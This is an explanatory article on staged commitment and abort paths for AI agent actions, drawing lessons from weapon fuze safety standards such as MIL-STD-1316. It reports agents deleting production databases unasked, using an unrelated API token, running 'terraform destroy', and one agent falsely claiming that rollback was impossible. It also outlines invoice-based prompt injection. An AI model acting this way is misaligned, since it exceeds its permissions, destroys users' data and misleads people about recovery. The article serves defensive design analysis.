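# Staged commitment and abort paths for autonomous AI actions

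## What makes an AI agent's action hard to take back?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that acts on outside systems with little or no human direction between steps. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as "send this email" or "delete this row", and it uses the result of each call to choose the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a task, reasons about it, calls tools, returns an answer or performs an action, and then resets. Companies now let agents change databases, release software, write to customers and pay bills.

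Many of these actions take full effect in one step. With staged commitment, the system instead prepares an action, checks it, and perhaps waits before letting it take effect. An abort path is a way to cancel the action before then. Software often has both on the screens people click through but not in the interfaces for programs, which agents mostly use.

### Three deleted databases

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the hosting provider Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after Railway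 had recovered the data.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing routine work in the company's test environment. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also gave control over everything else in the account. One request deleted the volume and the backups stored on it, which Crane said took nine seconds.

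The agent's written rules forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, the version control program, unless the user asked for them, and deleting a live database is much worse than those. But the token allowed the deletion, and Railway's servers checked only the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones existed but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

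PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It then recovered everything. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery and a later change to Railway's API. Railway's website had always let customers undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour undo period to the API.

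Two months earlier, the engineer Alexey Grigorev had lost two and a half years of student submissions from the course platform DataTalks.Club, more slowly and with a person watching. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes letting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing what it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the live system and began to build it all again. He noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the run, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, then wrote that a "terraform destroy" would be cleaner than deleting items individually.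 This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he did not stop it. The state file now described the live system, so the command removed all of it, including the database, network, load balancers and automated snapshots.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which partly explains it. But Terraform has a preview step and normally requires confirmation before it destroys anything. In his timeline, Grigorev attributes the loss to an auto-approve command, which skips that confirmation. Support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own console, and they restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now has the agent write a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself.

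The best-known earlier case dates from July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze. The database belonged to an application that the founder of SaaStr, a business software community, was building. The agent wrote afterwards that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts the case briefly.

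In all three cases, the people affected had bad information about whether they could get the data back. The Replit agent's answer was false, Grigorev's console showed no snapshots, and Railway's interface hid existing backups. This part of the problem seems underrated to me, because people may start building over data they wrongly think is gone, or let a risky command run because they wrongly think they have a backup.

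All three recoveries depended on a copy that the provider held, and many victims have no such copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. Among the reports with known recoverability, 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss, such as work that the user had not yet saved to version control. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the reported coding-agent failures it studied. These percentages are not failure rates per task, because people seldom report uneventful runs. Collections of incidents can also mix real losses with laboratory demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, separates the two and counts the Replit deletion as a real loss.

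### Commit points, aborts and safe states

An action's commit point is the last moment when anyone can cancel it without leaving any effect. On Railway's website, a volume deletion reached its commit point 48 hours after the click, but the API committed the deletion as soon as it received the request. The data and the action were the same in both cases, so the commit point depends on how the agent issues an action as well as on what the action does.

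Restoration returns a system exactly to its earlier state, as Railway did with the database. Compensation offsets an earlier action without erasing it, as a refund does. PocketOS needed more than restoration because the deletion had external effects, meaning consequences outside the systems the operator controls. For example, recovering the database did not help a customer who had stood at a rental counter on Saturday morning.

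Staging means preparing an action in full while holding back its effect. Terraform's preview is a simple example. (Engineers also use "staging" to mean a test copy of a system, which is different.) A gate is a check outside the agent that an action must pass before moving to its next stage. Railway's token check was a weak gate, since any holder of the token passed. The rule against destructive commands was text in the agent's input, and it wasn't a gate because nothing outside the agent enforced it.

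Aborting an action means ending it before its commit point and leaving the system in a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing further harm. Grigorev stopped the first Terraform run, but it had already created some of the duplicates, and the agent destroyed the database while cleaning up the half-built copy. If stopping the run had also removed what it had created, the agent would have had nothing to clean up.

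Researchers have given recovery less attention than it needs. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks and found more work on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it.

### A file, an email and a transfer

An action is reversible only if a record of the earlier state exists, someone has the authority to restore that state, and nobody outside has seen or used the result. Ordinary office tasks vary widely in which of these conditions they meet.

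An edit to a file is easy to reverse if an old version survives. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and Claude deleted the autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the files were recovered only because the storage service Dropbox kept a version history that Claude could not reach. A history within the agent's reach would have given less protection, as the PocketOS backups showed.

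Saved state does little to undo a sent email. The sender may have a perfect record of how things stood before, but has no control over the recipient's mailbox, and the recipient may already have read the message. In *The Data Rollback Problem*, Pan describes an agent that misreads a conversation and grants a customer a $1,000 refund. The company can reverse the refund but can't unsend the notice, and a correction reaches a customer who has already seen the original. Disclosing a secret is also hard to reverse. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, the owner can limit further damage by changing the password, but the stranger has still read it and may have used it.

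Whether a bank transfer can be undone depends mainly on whether someone has the authority to reverse it. In an extreme case in February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an autonomous trading agent, misread a social media user's request for a small donation and sent its entire holding of one cryptocurrency token, worth $441,000 (OECD, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, 2026). A blockchain preserves a full record of who held what before the transfer, but no one has the power to reverse the entry, so only the recipient could have sent the money back.

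Bank staff can intervene, but the money may have moved on by the time they try. The payer may then have to seek reimbursement, a form of compensation in which the fraudster keeps the money and somebody else bears the loss. The UK has two routes to reimbursement, one for payments the payer did not authorise and one for payments a fraudster tricked the payer into making. Arzu Abbasova argues in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, that a payment by a deceived agent fits neither route well. A bank can call the payment authorised because the business gave the agent its authority in advance. The second route covers deception of a consumer, and the rules do not settle what happens when the fraudster deceives software instead.

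### An invoice for €40,000

Suppose that a company gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox, its supplier register and its bank's payment interface, with the standing task of processing invoices. An email arrives, apparently from a regular supplier. It carries an invoice for €40,000 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The note asks the company to update the bank details and pay the invoice to the new account. An agent that simply does the job makes four tool calls:

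1. It reads the email and the invoice.
2. It replaces the account number in the supplier register.
3. It submits a payment of €40,000.
4. It emails the sender to confirm.

Reading changes nothing in the company's records, but it brings text by an unknown author into the agent's input. The change to the register looks like the file edit above, and the company can restore the old number if it kept it. But other payments also use the register, so if a colleague pays a second invoice from the same supplier that afternoon, the money goes to the new account without any further action by the agent. The payment's commit point lies in the bank's systems, over which the company has little control. The confirmation is the least costly of the four in money, but nobody can take it back once the recipient has read it. If the recipient is a fraudster, it also tells them that the new account is in use.

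The agent cannot tell from the email whether the request is genuine. If the agent acts on a fraudulent request, the company loses €40,000 and still owes the real supplier. If it refuses a genuine one, an honest supplier goes unpaid. A reasonable safe state would keep the old bank details in force, leave the invoice unpaid and refer the request to a member of staff. That state is safe for some days but not for months, because the supplier would eventually charge interest or stop delivering.

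Invoice fraud is older than AI agents. Britain lost £41.3 million to invoice and mandate scams in 2025, including £28 million from business and other non-personal accounts, according to figures from the trade body UK Finance reported in *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026). Agents give fraudsters another way to commit invoice fraud. In a hypothetical case close to this one, Abbasova has a fraudster hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to pay into a different account. This is prompt injection, which means planting text in an agent's input so that the agent follows it as an order. The business owner doesn't click on or approve anything. Researchers had already demonstrated a related weakness in June 2025 by showing that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists that event as a demonstration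 because no one documented harm to a customer.

### Why compare agents with fuzes?

A fuze is the device that makes a munition function at the intended moment. An explosion cannot be reversed, so the protection has to come before the commit point. For decades, published standards have set out how to stop fuzes from functioning at the wrong time, for example by requiring independent evidence of launch before a fuze arms. An AI agent about to send an email or transfer €40,000 is in much the same position, but its evidence can be less reliable. A fuze senses the physical conditions of launch and flight, while an agent in an accounts department may be acting on an email that anyone could have written.

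## How do weapon fuzes avoid arming too early?

A fuze must make the munition function at the target but keep it from functioning during years of storage and handling and the first moments of flight. Arming is the change from the safe condition to the one in which the fuze can function. Once a fuze has armed, any firing signal can make it function, even an accidental one. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a guide for new engineers at a US Navy weapons laboratory, therefore counts every unintended arming as a safety failure, even if nothing explodes.

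Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off accidentally, according to the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024). Second World War fuzes introduced the requirement for two independent signs of launch before arming. The US Navy issued the first edition of the present American standard, MIL-STD-1316, on 16 June 1967. The Defense Department's *Fuze, design safety, criteria for* (1970) was revision A and also replaced a separate munitions standard from 1969. NATO's counterpart is Standardization Agreement (STANAG) 4187, whose first edition NATO dates to October 1996.

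The detailed wording below is from revision E of the American standard. Revision F replaced it on 18 August 2017, and *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed that revision F was still valid. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026) report in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* that work on revision G has started and that NATO promulgated the current STANAG 4187 in June 2022. The American and NATO rules overlap heavily. Janow (2012) explained in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* that designers at the time had to comply with both revision E and the fourth edition of STANAG 4187, and that revision F would include the new NATO requirements and add some of its own.

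*MIL-STD-1316E* covers launched or dropped munitions. It excludes nuclear weapons and hand grenades, among others. It also excludes munitions placed by hand, which have no launch for a fuze to sense.

### Two independent safety features

A safety feature is a part of the fuze that can by itself prevent unintended arming. Revision E, in the copy that Integrated Publishing hosts, requires at least two. Each works roughly like a lock that opens only when the fuze senses a particular physical condition, such as a shell's acceleration or spin. At least two of the locks must respond to different conditions, and at least one must respond to something that happens after the munition starts to move.

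Designers should also avoid unlocking a fuze in response to conditions it might meet before launch. A lock that opened at any violent shock could open when a crate falls off a lorry. Sustained acceleration is a safer condition, because a rocket motor pushes for much longer than the shock of a fall lasts, and hardly anything in a warehouse does the same.

The safety features must be independent, which *MIL-STD-1316E* defines as neither the operation nor the failure of one affecting the integrity of another. According to Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*, the board that certifies Army fuzes also requires the features to sense different environments, and it does not count velocity and acceleration as different. A munition gains velocity by accelerating, so anything that produced false evidence of one would probably produce false evidence of the other.

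The board would therefore normally reject two physically separate locks that both responded to launch acceleration. It makes an exception for multi-stage rockets, where each stage pushes separately and the fuze can check that the second push arrives within an expected period. Janow also warns against a second feature that amounts to "a lock on a lock", because only the inner lock then holds the fuze safe, and if it fails, both are defeated. Two approvals in an accounts department would be similarly weak if both approvers looked only at the supplier's email.

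### Events and environments

Fuze engineers distinguish environments, such as sustained acceleration, from events, such as the cable between a missile and its launcher disconnecting, the control fins deploying, or the guidance system signaling that it is working. The Army board wants fuzes to rely on environments wherever possible. A cable can come loose during handling, and a faulty computer can send a launch signal while the missile sits in its rack. Sustained acceleration is much better evidence of a launch because it is part of the launch itself and very little else produces it.

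Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, asked a conference of fuze engineers to find the fault in a proposed arming environment. The fuze would receive an intent-to-launch signal and, a second later, sense that the cable had disconnected. The missile's guidance processor would then confirm that its sensor had measured enough acceleration for long enough.

The intent signal and the disconnection are both events. The acceleration is an environment, but the fuze relies on a report from the guidance processor instead of sensing it directly. The board's guidelines allow raw sensor readings to pass through a guidance computer if the computer does not modify them and the fuze does its own processing. If the guidance computer processes the readings, it also becomes safety-critical. Certifying such a computer is expensive and cumbersome, according to Janow, whereas processing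 the raw readings in the fuze adds little cost or complexity.

Some munitions offer no practical second environment. The board may then accept an event instead, but it wants extra logic, such as having the fuze ignore the event outside a set time window.

Revision E itself makes an exception. An action taken to start a launch may count as an environment if its signal "irreversibly commits the munition to complete the launch cycle". A launch command that nobody can cancel is much stronger evidence that the munition is about to leave than one the crew can still cancel, which could leave the munition in the launcher with people standing next to it. The foreword to revision F, which Lalbahadur reproduced, lists a clarification of how safety features operate but not the removal of this exception.

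Fuzes therefore use commitment to a launch as evidence for arming, and do nothing to keep that commitment reversible. By the time a fuze starts to arm, the launch decision has normally passed its commit point, and the remaining safety features protect the crew from the weapon they have just launched. None of these rules depends on whether the launch was a good idea or the target was the right one. This limits the comparison with AI agents, because the main reason to stage an agent's €40,000 payment is to give somebody time to notice a mistake and cancel it.

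### One step at a time

Under revision E, only an intentional launch may start the arming sequence. In the preview of revision F, a fuze must be able to arm only through a sequence of actions that result from sensing environments during and after launch. If an expected environment does not occur, the sequence stops and the munition stays safe. It must also be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

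According to the preview, the energy for arming should also preferably come from the launch. A fuze in a warehouse then lacks both the energy and the evidence it needs to arm. Designers may use stored energy if launch energy is impractical, but they must show that no failure of the energy source would violate the limits on unintended arming.

A single-point failure is one fault that defeats the whole safety system. Revision E allows none before the arming sequence or at its start. During the sequence, designers must keep them to a minimum and confine them to a very short period at or near the end of the arming delay. Forbidding them entirely would be hard because arming removes protections one after another, and just before the end only one may be left. The rule for electrical safety features is stricter because the fuze must not arm or function early even if all of them fail.

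According to Janow's preview, Revision F was also to require that the parts controlling the safety features be functionally separate from other processes. If separation was technically impossible, the shared parts, including any software, would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the same standard, and the designer would have to explain to the reviewers why the munition was still safe. Lalbahadur's *US and NATO Fuzing Related Standards* also listed dedicated and isolated control of safety logic among the coming changes.

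Fowler argues for a separate safety device partly because of how organisations behave. Each extra function forces design compromises, draws attention away from safety, and makes it harder to justify the cost of a very conservative design. The PocketOS token, which covered both web domains and the production database, illustrates the risk of combining functions.

Revision E also requires designers to put electronic safety logic in hardware or firmware, which is software stored so that a running program cannot readily change it. The firmware must survive any conditions that the rest of the fuze would survive. The Army board wants a fuze's built-in checks limited to whether its connections are intact, and does not support operating the safety features to test them. Opening a lock to test it removes its protection during the test.

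### How far away is safe?

Just after launch, a munition is still close to the people who fired it, so sensing the launch is not enough to arm the fuze safely. Revision E therefore requires an arming delay, measured in time or distance, that assures the munition can reach safe separation under all its defined operating conditions.

The Army board defines the safe separation distance as the distance at which the launch crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that itself has a 50% chance of breaking exposed skin. The crew is therefore still in some danger at that distance. The safe separation distance depends on how the munition breaks up, not on the fuze. The arming distance is a property of the fuze, and the designer has to set it with the safe separation distance in mind.

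Lalbahadur illustrated the difference with two cars travelling at 50 miles per hour. If road safety authorities set the safe gap at five car lengths, a fuze that armed at 5.1 would respect that gap, but one that armed at three would not.

Janow describes medium-calibre rounds that soldiers can command to burst in the air, for use in cities and against enemies behind obstacles. Because of these uses, the rounds' minimum engagement distance can be shorter than the safe separation distance, and a crew firing at a very close target then accepts more than the usual risk. The rounds may also fly over friendly troops, and a safe distance measured from the launch crew does not protect those troops. The board prefers a design that uses the launch environments to make arming possible but delays final arming until the burst point.

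### How often may a fuze fail?

Revision E sets numerical limits for the whole period from manufacture to safe separation, or to the point at which friendly forces no longer need protection. *MIL-STD-1316E* gives separate limits for arming and for functioning:

| Period | Unintended arming | Unintended functioning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the arming sequence starts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
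| Before exit from the launch tube, if there is one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center gave the same figures in 2024 and cited revision F. The arming limit loosens by a factor of 1,000 between storage and safe separation, likely because a munition may spend years near people in storage and transport but only moments near the crew after launch.

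The limit on functioning stays at one in a million while the munition is in the tube. If a design only just met the arming limit there, one fuze in 10,000 would arm too early, and no more than one in a hundred of those could function in the tube without breaking the limit on functioning. The fuze therefore needs further protection even after it has wrongly armed.

These limits are far stricter than the usual requirements for a fuze to work. Fowler gives a reliability requirement of up to 99.5%, which would allow one fuze in 200 to fail at the target, but the same fuze may fail unsafely only once in a million opportunities. Fowler notes that making a fuze safer does not normally make it more reliable. Under the standard's fail-safe principle, safety takes priority over reliability, because a fuze with a broken component is supposed not to function.

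Nobody can establish a rate of one in a million by testing alone. Even if every test succeeded, engineers would need about three million tests to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million, and those tests would have to represent every condition from the factory to combat. Revision E calls for testing and analysis to the extent practical, and the analysis includes fault trees.

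### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the accident that the designers want to avoid, such as arming in storage, and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) traces the method to American aerospace and missile programmes of the 1960s. Two kinds of connection do most of the work:

- **AND:** the accident needs every failure below this point. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply.
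- **OR:** any one of the failures is enough. For two independent failures with probabilities A and B, the result is A + B − (A × B).

Suppose a fuze has two safety features, each of which wrongly opens in storage once in 1,000 cases, and the fuze arms only if both open. If the failures are independent, the probability of arming is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which just meets the limit. If one feature opening were enough to arm the fuze, the probability would be almost 2 in 1,000, about 2,000 times the limit.

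Engineers often simplify the OR rule to A + B, which works well for small probabilities but badly for large ones. In the Armaments Center's example, three people each flip a coin, and simple addition gives a 150% probability that at least one gets heads. The correct answer is 87.5%. The Center calls the exact rule an "exclusive or" in its presentation, but that name is wrong because the formula includes the case in which both failures happen.

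This matters because, under the Army board's guidance, software and microprocessor logic can enter the tree with a failure probability on the order of 100%. The board makes this worst-case assumption because it is hard to put a defensible number on complicated software. The assumption also lets engineers remove the whole software branch from the analysis and ask whether the rest of the fuze is safe without it.

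Assuming that the software will fail helps only if it is joined by an AND connection to something much more reliable, so that both must fail. For example, a software-controlled trigger might sit behind a hardware barrier that fails once in a million cases. With the software's failure probability set to 100%, the combined probability is 1 × 1/1,000,000, so the fuze still meets the limit. If the software could bypass the barrier, the connection would be an OR, and the combined probability would be 100% however reliable the barrier was. The designers would then have to change the design or analyse the software after all. Revision E requires detailed analysis and testing of any software that directly controls or removes a safety feature.

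The same exercise works for the deletion at PocketOS. If we assume that the agent would send the harmful request, the only other safeguard is Railway's token check, which was certain to fail once the agent had found the token. The combined probability of an immediate deletion was therefore 1 × 1, or 100%. Better instructions for the agent would not have changed this result, because the calculation already ignores them.

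Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and even a rare shared cause can greatly raise the risk. If the two features each fail once in 1,000 cases, and a shared cause such as extreme heat also defeats both once in 100,000 cases, the probability that both fail rises from one in a million to about 11 in a million. The shared cause accounts for most of that risk, even though it is a hundred times rarer than the failure of either feature. Checks by two AI models with similar training may have the same problem.

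*MIL-STD-1316E* already required that fuzes not be susceptible to common-mode failures. It used the term broadly, giving the example of two parts that fail because both get too hot. Revision F distinguishes common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several parts fail, though perhaps in different ways, from common-mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way, though perhaps for different reasons. Common-cause failures are the ones that matter for the calculation above.

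The Armaments Center acknowledges that the numbers in a fault tree depend on engineers' assumptions, and says the main purpose of the tree is to show that a design has no single-point failures. A result above 100% shows that the analyst has misunderstood the system, and an analyst who relies on probabilities below one in a trillion has misunderstood the purpose of the analysis. Guidance on how to build the trees was still scattered across several documents in 2024, and in August 2026 Ostar-Exel and Picinic listed a dedicated procedure as in preparation.

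Independent experts therefore review the designs. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires a safety board to review every new or altered fuze and every new application of an existing one. An Army certificate covers one configuration in one application. Janow complains that some contractors and defence officials had implied to potential customers that a certified fuze would automatically pass in another weapon. However, the board's process chart shows that the official responsible for the programme can decide to go ahead without a certificate.

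### The Forrestal fire

On 29 July 1967, six weeks after the Navy issued the first MIL-STD-1316, a Zuni rocket fired by accident on the deck of the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, off Vietnam. Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History* attributes the firing to a power surge in a parked F-4 Phantom as the aircraft switched from external to internal power. The rocket flew about 100 feet across the deck and ruptured another aircraft's fuel tank. Bombs then exploded in the burning fuel. The fire killed 134 crew members, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft.

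The accident began when a rocket motor ignited, so it was not a warhead fuze failure. A separate standard, *MIL-STD-1901A*, now sets similar rules for such ignition systems. It forbids arming until a valid launch has occurred or the intent to launch has been confirmed, allows no single-point failure before arming begins, and requires designers to delay arming as long as operations permit.

Several precautions had weakened by the time of the surge. In *Fire Aboard Ship*, a Navy account for the fiftieth anniversary, Collins (2017) reports that somebody had plugged in the rocket's "pig tail" too early, connecting the rocket electrically to the aircraft. If the lead had been unplugged, a surge in the aircraft could not have reached the rocket through it. The launcher was a second safeguard, but Naval Safety Command lists flaws in the launcher's design. It also lists waivers and improvised changes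 to procedure under the time pressure of combat, poor communication about those changes, and too little involvement by the chain of command.

In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the early connection and a fault in the launcher, because the accident required both. Once the lead was in place, the first failure was certain, and safety depended entirely on the launcher, which had known kinds of electrical weakness around it. Multiplying the two probabilities beforehand would also have underestimated the risk, because time pressure can relax many procedures at once. That makes it a common cause of failure, as heat is for electronic parts.

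Naval Safety Command concludes that one sailor's failure to follow procedure can defeat a robust system of controls. That fits poorly with the waiver in its own list of causes, because people who use a waiver have permission to depart from a procedure. Collins reports that the official investigation found a number of mistakes but did not fault any one person. The precautions on the Forrestal depended partly on people following a sequence under pressure. A crew in a hurry can plug in a lead early, but it has no comparable way to give a fuze several seconds of launch acceleration while the munition is still on deck.

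## How can an armed munition be made safe again?

Most fuzes cannot return to a safe state once armed. An artillery shell is in the air for seconds or minutes, nobody can reach it, and past safe separation the crew wants it to stay armed. Being able to disarm matters more for remotely controlled munitions and for those that wait in place, such as mines and demolition charges. Friendly troops may enter the area, or the fighting may move elsewhere, while these munitions wait. In a commanded disarm, an armed munition returns to its safe state on an operator's order.

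The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) similarly defines an unmanned system as one that can return or be recovered, which includes unattended munitions but not missiles, rockets or artillery. The guide also warns that a weapon without direct human control could reach a target that is no longer hostile, where a person might have noticed the change and held back. Better arming rules would not prevent this, because the fuze would have armed correctly on the way.

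Some munitions must also become safe after they have been launched or deployed. Under FMV's *H VAS 2020* (2020), the Swedish defence materiel agency's weapon safety rules, a torpedo that misses its target must not remain live. A drifting mine must become safe within an hour of deployment, and a moored mine as soon as it comes loose. Land mines must become safe after a certain time, either automatically or by remote control. FMV lists these rules under international law. In most of these cases, a clock or a physical event triggers the change, so the munition becomes safe even if everyone has forgotten it.

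### Munitions placed by hand

A charge set on the ground by hand has no acceleration or spin for its fuze to sense. The U.S. Department of Defense's standard for such munitions, *MIL-STD-1911A*, relies on deliberate human actions instead. Like the standard for launched munitions, it requires at least two independent safety features. The soldier must release each one with a different action, in a set order, before the munition can arm. A strap that catches on a branch might release one feature, but it is unlikely to release them all in the right order.

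FMV similarly calls for two different manual operations, done almost at the same time and preferably in a fixed order. For munitions that can sense a launch, it says safety should not depend on operating procedures. It accepts that dependence for hand-placed munitions but requires that they come with instructions.

Human actions are weaker evidence than sustained acceleration, because a tired or misinformed soldier can perform both actions correctly at the wrong time. Confirmation steps for AI agents have the same weakness, since an agent that has decided to pay the €40,000 invoice will complete two confirmations as readily as one.

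*MIL-STD-1911A* requires the probability of a safety failure to be below one in a million until somebody intentionally starts the arming process, the same limit as for launched munitions. After that, the standard sets no number and leaves the acceptable rate to the responsible safety authority. It also calls for an arming delay wherever feasible, so that the soldier can get away. With the authority's approval, designers may delay firing instead of arming, but this protects the soldier less because the munition may already be armed while the soldier is still beside it.

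The standard requires manual safety features to be reversible unless the munition's own requirements specify otherwise, so a soldier who has released one can normally put it back. It also requires that, as far as feasible, a broken part or a step performed out of order leave the munition unable to arm or stay armed.

The munition must also show clearly whether it is armed, and a failed indicator must never show an armed munition as safe. That error may kill whoever picks the munition up, whereas showing a safe munition as armed only wastes a disposal team's time. By the same reasoning, a backup system that cannot confirm a copy exists should show that there is none.

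A munition switched back to "safe" can still be dangerous if it holds the energy to fire. For electrically fired munitions, *MIL-STD-1911A* therefore requires a way to dissipate the firing energy whenever an armed munition returns to the non-armed condition, with protection against common-mode failures. If nobody can restore the munition to its pre-deployment condition, the design must allow sterilisation, which permanently prevents it from functioning. Self-destruction is an acceptable alternative once the munition has properly armed. The design must also help bomb disposal teams make the munition safe with their own tools, presumably because sterilisation and self-destruction can fail.

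### What must deactivation achieve?

The Swedish rules set out more fully what a return to safety involves. FMV distinguishes between "shall", which is binding, and "should", which is a strong preference:

| Deactivation rule | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Provide at least the safety of the original safe mode | Shall |
| Show unambiguously whether the system is safe | Shall |
| Allow safe handling afterwards, if disposal or recycling is planned | Shall |
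| Remove all initiation energy | Should |
| Still work if an unrelated part of the fuze has failed | Should |
| Need no special tools | Should |

The rule requires a high level of safety. Making a deactivated munition merely safer than an armed one would not be enough, because soldiers may carry it back to a depot, where it could spend years near people.

Similarly, if the company stops the €40,000 payment but leaves the approval valid, a program that automatically retries failed payments could still send the money. The company is back where it started only after it withdraws the approval and restores the supplier's old bank details.

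The rule about unrelated failures matters because operators are most likely to want to disarm a munition when something has gone wrong with it, and the same fault could also block the disarm function. This is the common-cause problem from fault trees. FMV made the rule only a "should", which is a little surprising, though full independence may be hard to achieve in a small device whose parts share a battery and a casing.

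A binding rule requires the fuze to end up neutralised or deactivated if the current supply stops before arming is complete. Where two electrical signals control arming, at least one must depend on a continuous supply. A half-armed munition therefore cannot lose power and later resume arming from where it stopped. Grigorev's interrupted Terraform run had no such protection and left a half-built system behind.

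### Spider

Spider is an American munition system that was meant to combine remote control with several ways of becoming safe. The Army wanted it to replace anti-personnel mines because a 2004 policy ended the use of persistent landmines after 2010 and called for alternatives that could destroy or deactivate themselves. *Spider*, a 2010 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a field of up to 63 control units, each holding up to six small grenade launchers or other munitions. An operator controls all the units from a station up to four kilometres away.

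Spider could originally engage targets autonomously. By 2010 it had lost that ability, and an operator had to control every engagement. A tripline could still report that somebody had crossed it, but the commit point came later, when the operator ordered the munition to fire, rather than at the victim's step as in a conventional tripwire mine.

In fiscal year 2008 the Army started a separate programme to make up for the loss of the autonomous mode. DOT&E also found that Spider's effectiveness depended on efficient communication between operators and observers, clear rules of engagement and training. With these in place, it worked well as a weapon. In a May 2010 test at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, soldiers set up the munition fields on time, maintained them and achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 missions.

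The safety features performed much worse. A Spider control unit sterilises itself if it detects tampering, presumably to stop an enemy from capturing and reusing it. In the same test, 22 of 43 new units sterilised themselves without being tampered with. DOT&E blamed the complexity of the software and safety features. The Army also wanted to reuse each unit up to seven times before repair, but only nine of 30 met that requirement. DOT&E judged the system effective but "not operationally suitable", and recommended considering software changes to prevent sterilisation while soldiers set up or recover the munitions.

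By the standards of fuze safety, these units failed safely, because a sterilised unit is in a safe state. But losing half the new units to false alarms leaves gaps in an obstacle meant to protect soldiers, and the Army needed more logistical support to replace them. Constant control also takes power. A platoon running 20 control units and a radio relay for 60 hours could use up to 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400.

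The Army corrected some of the problems, and DOT&E reported in 2012 that the fixes had worked in contractor and government tests and were ready for more realistic trials. It still rated Spider's suitability as poor because the system was complex, required extensive training and had control units of unproven reliability. The Army had already fielded early production systems but postponed its decision on full production. These results cover 2010 to 2012, and later versions may have done better.

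### New rules for remotely controlled fuzes

An "off/on/off" munition can arm, return to a safe state and arm again. Engineers have been working on general rules for such systems for over a decade. In 2015, Lalbahadur listed American safety requirements for wirelessly controlled munitions of this kind among the documents in preparation.

Armed drones have since made the problem more urgent, because a drone may return with its munition unused and somebody then has to approach it. In July 2025 the US defence secretary said every squad would have cheap, expendable drones and gave weapons safety boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones.

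The new American guideline, JOTP-057, covers the development, testing and delivery of "safe and recoverable" remotely controlled fuzing systems for lethal drones, according to Ostar-Exel and Picinic. Their August 2026 presentation lists it as a recent accomplishment but gives no publication date. The presentation also appears to class the guideline as optional, depending on the application, and the general fuze standard as mandatory. Work has also begun on revising the 1998 standard for hand-placed munitions.

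NATO's counterpart is STANAG 4809, which covers the safety design of remotely controlled safety, arming and functioning systems. Ostar-Exel and Picinic described it as still in process and gave September 2026 as its ratification date. That date has passed, but there appears to be no public confirmation that the allies ratified it, so it is safest to treat it as a draft for now.

### Ending an engagement

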